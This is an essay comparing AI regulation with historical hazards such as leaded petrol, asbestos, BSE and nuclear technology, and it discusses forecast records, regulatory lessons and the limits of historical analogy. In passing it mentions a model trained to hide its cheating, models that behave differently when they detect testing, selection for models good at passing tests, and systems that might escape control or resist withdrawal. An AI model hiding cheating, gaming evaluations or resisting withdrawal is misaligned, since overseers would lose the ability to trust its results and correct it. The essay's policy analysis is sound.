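Leaded petrol was on sale for 52 years before the United States began to phase it out. A ten-year study that started in 1923, when sales began, could have prevented the harm done in the remaining 42 years. Those years were 81% of the period and accounted for an even larger share of the harm, because sales grew. If a company sells an AI model for one year, a two-year study that starts at launch will finish too late to get that model withdrawn, so it is useful only if its findings also apply to later models.

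Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and then Fable 5.1. It announced the next version on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which works out to a new version about every eleven weeks. At that rate, by the end of a two-year study of Fable 5, customers would be using a model nine versions newer.

New versions can also be far more capable. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, so more than half of the year's improvement came between those two versions. An official who decided from the 2025 figure that freelancers had nothing to worry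 about would have relied on research that was accurate when published but badly out of date a year later.

Asbestos makers answered critical studies by saying that they described old products. When an AI company says the same, it will sometimes be right, and a fault that disappeared with the old model no longer does harm. Researchers can check by running the same test on each new version, which may take days instead of years. DelusionEval took a similar approach to delusional spirals and found that the behaviour persisted in newer chatbots.

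Laws can go out of date just as quickly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Washington University Law Review, 2026) examines SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ computer operations and cost more than $100 million. In 2024 the two limits applied to roughly the same models. But one projection had the price of that much computing falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. If it fell at a steady rate, it would drop below $100 million after about 16 months, and the bill would no longer have covered models just above the computing limit. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing limit but not lowered the cost limit.

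An earlier draft avoided this problem by also covering any model that developers could expect to perform as well as those above the limit. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. The clause would have stayed useful longer than a fixed number, though developers and officials would have argued about which models performed equally well.

### Forecasts written down in advance

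Nobody at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol recorded a probability that the fuel would harm children, so historians have to infer from speeches and letters what the delegates expected. Many people have published dated, numerical forecasts about AI, and anyone can compare those with the results.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

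| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
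| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |
| No large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | Correct |

"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the speed predicted in their own scenario of extremely fast progress. They later raised this estimate to 75%.

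Forecasts made at the time therefore differed. The median forecaster in Epoch's survey expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, expected only 32% a year later. A critic could quote the survey to argue that rapid progress was foreseeable, and a company could quote Todd to argue the opposite. A fair judge would consider the full range of forecasts and which of them the person being judged had seen.

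Even a forecast that looks foolish afterwards may have been reasonable. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, and it did so more than a year early. But events with a 7% chance should happen 7% of the time, so one surprise proves little. The usual remedy is to average a score over many forecasts, such as the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − result)²

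The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Because the event happened, Todd's 7% forecast scores 0.86, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If it had not happened, Todd would have scored 0.005, and the 50% forecast would still have scored 0.25. Over many forecasts, people score best by stating the probability they actually believe. The scoring doesn't rely on people's memories of what they thought, which hindsight bias can distort.

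The records also affect who can credibly claim to have been surprised. A regulator who relied on superforecasters in 2025 can honestly say that respected forecasters expected slower progress. Company leaders have a much weaker claim if they publicly predicted something close to what happened. However, the forecasts that Todd scored cover AI's abilities, use and revenue, not how many people it would hurt. Developers could also publish, before each release, how many serious incidents of each kind they expect in the first few months.

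### Lessons that carry over as they stand

The European Environment Agency drew its twelve lessons from products that mostly changed slowly. Five of the lessons hardly depend on that slow pace, so they apply to AI with little alteration.

One lesson that carries over is to reduce the obstacles between scientific disciplines. The European Environment Agency describes how MTBE, a petrol additive that seemed to solve the problem of lead, passed an assessment based on knowledge of engines and air pollution. It later leaked from storage tanks and gave groundwater a bad taste and smell, although the relevant information had been available. OpenAI was similarly slow to include emotional reliance, a subject for psychologists, in its standard safety tests. Involving more disciplines can also create more doubt. Researchers studying the collapse of bird populations around the North American Great Lakes,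 for example, kept suggesting new possible causes. But they were trying to explain a known harm, whereas a test before release looks for harms a product might cause, so adding disciplines to it is more likely to produce extra warnings than excuses for inaction.

The advice to examine claimed benefits as closely as risks also applies well to AI. After people had used radiation to fit children's shoes and remove unwanted hair, radiation experts in the 1950s adopted a rule that the benefits must justify each use. Companies that sell AI agents could report success rates for particular kinds of work, since even a model that succeeds on 41.3% of freelance projects fails on most of them. But users discover many benefits of a general-purpose model only after its release, and a strict rule would have blocked those uses. So it makes more sense to require evidence for the uses a company advertises than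 for every possible use.

Regulators should also listen to workers and users, because their complaints are good evidence that something has gone wrong. During the BSE crisis, British slaughterhouse workers knew that people were ignoring the rules on separating risky offal from meat, but senior officials did not. ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within days. But people can be badly wrong about their own safety, so their reassurances are poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Asbestos workers used to point to the healthy pensioners at the company's Christmas party, overlooking those who had died or were too sick to attend. Satisfied chatbot users are a similarly selected group, and some of them liked the flattery.

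Regulators' independence matters at least as much for AI as it did for chemicals. The British body that handled BSE was responsible to the farming industry first and to consumers second. In 1988 its scientific advisers thought the science might justify keeping all cattle brains out of human food, but they did not recommend it because they considered it politically impossible. Governments that want to lead the world in AI put their advisers under similar pressure. But many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, so a regulator that avoided them all might not understand the tests. Regulators can still take evidence from companies without letting them decide what it means, and advisers can say what the science supports before anyone discusses what is politically possible.

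Finally, governments should remove the institutional obstacles that keep warnings from the people who need them. Britain's agriculture ministry knew about BSE for some 17 months before it told the health department. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic would release six or seven versions of a model in that time. Secrecy is easier to justify in AI than it was for the ministry, because anyone who learns of an unrepaired jailbreak can use it. That is a reason to share such jailbreaks confidentially with a few responsible agencies, which would still have given the June 2026 decision the outside review it lacked.

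### Lessons that need changing

Long-term monitoring is the clearest example. A British committee warned in the late 1960s that antibiotics in animal feed could breed resistant bacteria, and according to the European Environment Agency, nobody followed up the warning properly until the 1990s. To monitor AI's effects, researchers would have to follow people across many products and repeat the same tests on every new version. Such a study could show that heavy chatbot users are becoming lonelier without showing which company is responsible.

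Developers searching for blind spots should also keep some tests out of training, because training can hide a problem without fixing it. European countries reduced local air pollution in the 1950s partly by building taller chimneys, which carried the sulphur further away and contributed to acid rain in Scandinavia, where the people responsible weren't looking. OpenAI also moved a problem out of sight when it accidentally trained a model to hide its cheating. Keeping some tests out of training may not be enough, because a company that releases only the versions that pass will gradually select for models that are good at passing those tests.

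The agency also tells regulators to allow for real-world conditions. Engineers assumed that PCBs would stay inside closed electrical equipment, but they leaked, and some people disposed of them illegally. Hospitals have used radiation doses that differ by a factor of 100 for the same examination. In these cases, people handled the product in ways regulators had not expected. An AI system may also behave differently in testing than in ordinary use because it detects that it is being tested. Small staged releases would show how it behaves in ordinary use while putting fewer people at risk, though they may miss rare harms.

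Regulators can apply the lesson about respecting the values of different social groups only if they can identify the groups affected. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* describes how this worked for genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the mayor objected to leaving the safety of new experiments at Harvard and MIT to scientists alone. A board that included residents held public meetings twice a week that autumn. It recommended going beyond the federal rules by adding site inspections and a permanent local committee. The city council unanimously adopted its recommendations in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

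Cambridge could do this because the laboratories were in the city. An AI model runs on distant computers and serves people in many countries who disagree about how it should behave, so no town meeting could represent them. National or international panels of citizens could take its place, at least on questions such as how a chatbot should treat children. Treating public disgust as knowledge is also risky. The European Environment Agency observes that people were revolted to learn that farmers fed animal remains to cattle, and that respecting this feeling would have limited BSE. But the agency chose this example after learning that the feed was dangerous. Many people also distrusted irradiated food, which was safe.

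The advice to avoid paralysis by analysis needs the most careful revision. The agency lists several levels of proof, from scientific suspicion of risk, through reasonable grounds for concern and the balance of evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Sweden's 1973 chemical law used both extremes, letting regulators act on suspicion but requiring manufacturers to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt. If AI regulators adopted reasonable grounds for concern as their only standard, it would cover nearly every advanced model, because the heads of AI companies have themselves warned of disaster.

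A better rule would require less proof for restrictions that are easier to reverse or that might prevent worse harm. A suspicion could be enough to pause a hosted model's release briefly, while a permanent ban would need much more evidence. The main objection is that temporary measures often become permanent, so a pause should end on a fixed date unless the government publishes new evidence for extending it.

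### Lessons that fit badly

The first of the twelve lessons, to respond to ignorance as well as to known risks, is good general advice, but the European Environment Agency's warning signs of novelty, persistence and wide spread do little to separate dangerous AI models from safe ones. Persistence does, however, very clearly separate open weights from hosted models. The agency also found that obvious short-term effects came before less obvious long-term ones for asbestos, benzene, PCBs, radiation and sulphur dioxide. Developers might similarly treat a model that cheats on simple tasks as more likely to cause other trouble. But BSE and CFCs had no such early effects, so good behaviour on simple tasks would not prove that a model is safe.

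The advice to promote diverse technologies fits AI even less well. The agency argues that a hidden danger does less damage when people use several competing products than when one has a near monopoly, as asbestos did. This is true of accidental faults, since a single bad update could affect everyone if they all relied on one model. But where one dangerous release could harm people everywhere, more developers mean more chances of a mistake. If each developer had an independent 5% chance of making such a release, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten.

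Competition may also raise each developer's own risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and in which spending on safety can even increase risk by encouraging people to deploy immature systems sooner. Defenders of diversity can answer that a few dominant companies would be hard to regulate and might abuse their power. Both dangers are real, and the history of chemicals is little help in choosing between them, because a second refrigerator manufacturer did not make the first one's gas more dangerous. The other half of this lesson, comparing a product with its alternatives, works as well for AI as for chemicals. A school, for example, can compare an AI tutor with smaller classes or a better textbook.

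### How to use a historical analogy

People also compare AI with technologies other than chemicals and drugs. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares it with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The comparison covers how serious the risks were, whether the technology had both military and civilian uses, how expensive it was to enter the field, and whether there was something physical to control.

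Different answers to these questions point to different models for governing AI. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, then nuclear controls are a useful guide. If its risks are small, governments could leave most rules to technical communities, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer recommends cooperation between government and researchers, as in genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the American attempt to control encryption. Export controls failed to stop encryption software from spreading, and free-speech law made it doubtful whether the government could restrict the software.

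Training a leading AI model takes enormous amounts of specialised hardware, which governments can track, but copying a published model costs almost nothing. Controls on chips may therefore slow the development of new models without affecting those already published.

The nuclear precedent also shows how hard it is to learn from success. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but according to Vermeer only ten have ever acquired them. The warning may have been exaggerated, or it may have helped to bring about the treaties that prevented what it predicted. Either way, someone listing failed predictions could count it as a false alarm. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, adds that there was only one nuclear age, so nobody can observe how it would have gone under other policies.

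Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison against critics who say AI and nuclear weapons are too different, and identifies three uses for it that do not require a close resemblance. Concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, help people describe rivalry over AI. People can also learn from mistakes such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. And ambitious proposals are easier to discuss when people know that governments once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

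This is a good defence of using analogy to find ideas, but not of using it to judge people. Hatz counts it as a lesson whether or not a nuclear policy would work for AI, so hardly any comparison could turn out to be useless. The hindsight critique uses the past to argue that particular people are behaving badly now. That argument works only if the two cases are alike in whatever made the earlier conduct wrong.

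Andrews makes the related point that the strength of an analogy depends on whether the similarities are relevant and whether differences cancel them out, not on how many similarities there are. Medical researchers test drugs on mice because mice resemble people in many useful ways, then check the results in people because mice also differ. With thalidomide, mice were a poor guide to whether the drug would cause birth defects in people.

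Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend using several analogies and noting where each one fails. They point out that people who want scientists to control dangerous research usually cite the early nuclear physicists or the genetic engineers of the 1970s, but that scientists did not decide the rules alone in either case. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that these papers were disappearing from an American journal and concluded that they had been right to suspect a weapon. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one topic could likewise alert its rivals that the topic is important.

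A critic making the hindsight critique should therefore choose a precedent that fits the accusation. If the critic accuses a company of controlling the research on its own product, leaded petrol is a fair comparison, and the critic should check whether outsiders can test the product independently. If the complaint is that nobody is counting cases of a common harm, Vioxx is closer, and the critic should find out whether anyone could link usage records to medical records. Neither precedent helps much with a system that might escape human control, because leaded petrol and Vioxx could not resist being withdrawn.

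Hatz suggests that the most relevant analogy for AI might shift faster than researchers can study it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 resembled a drug recall because Anthropic had the only copies. If someone had stolen the weights and published them that evening, the comparison would have stopped being useful overnight.
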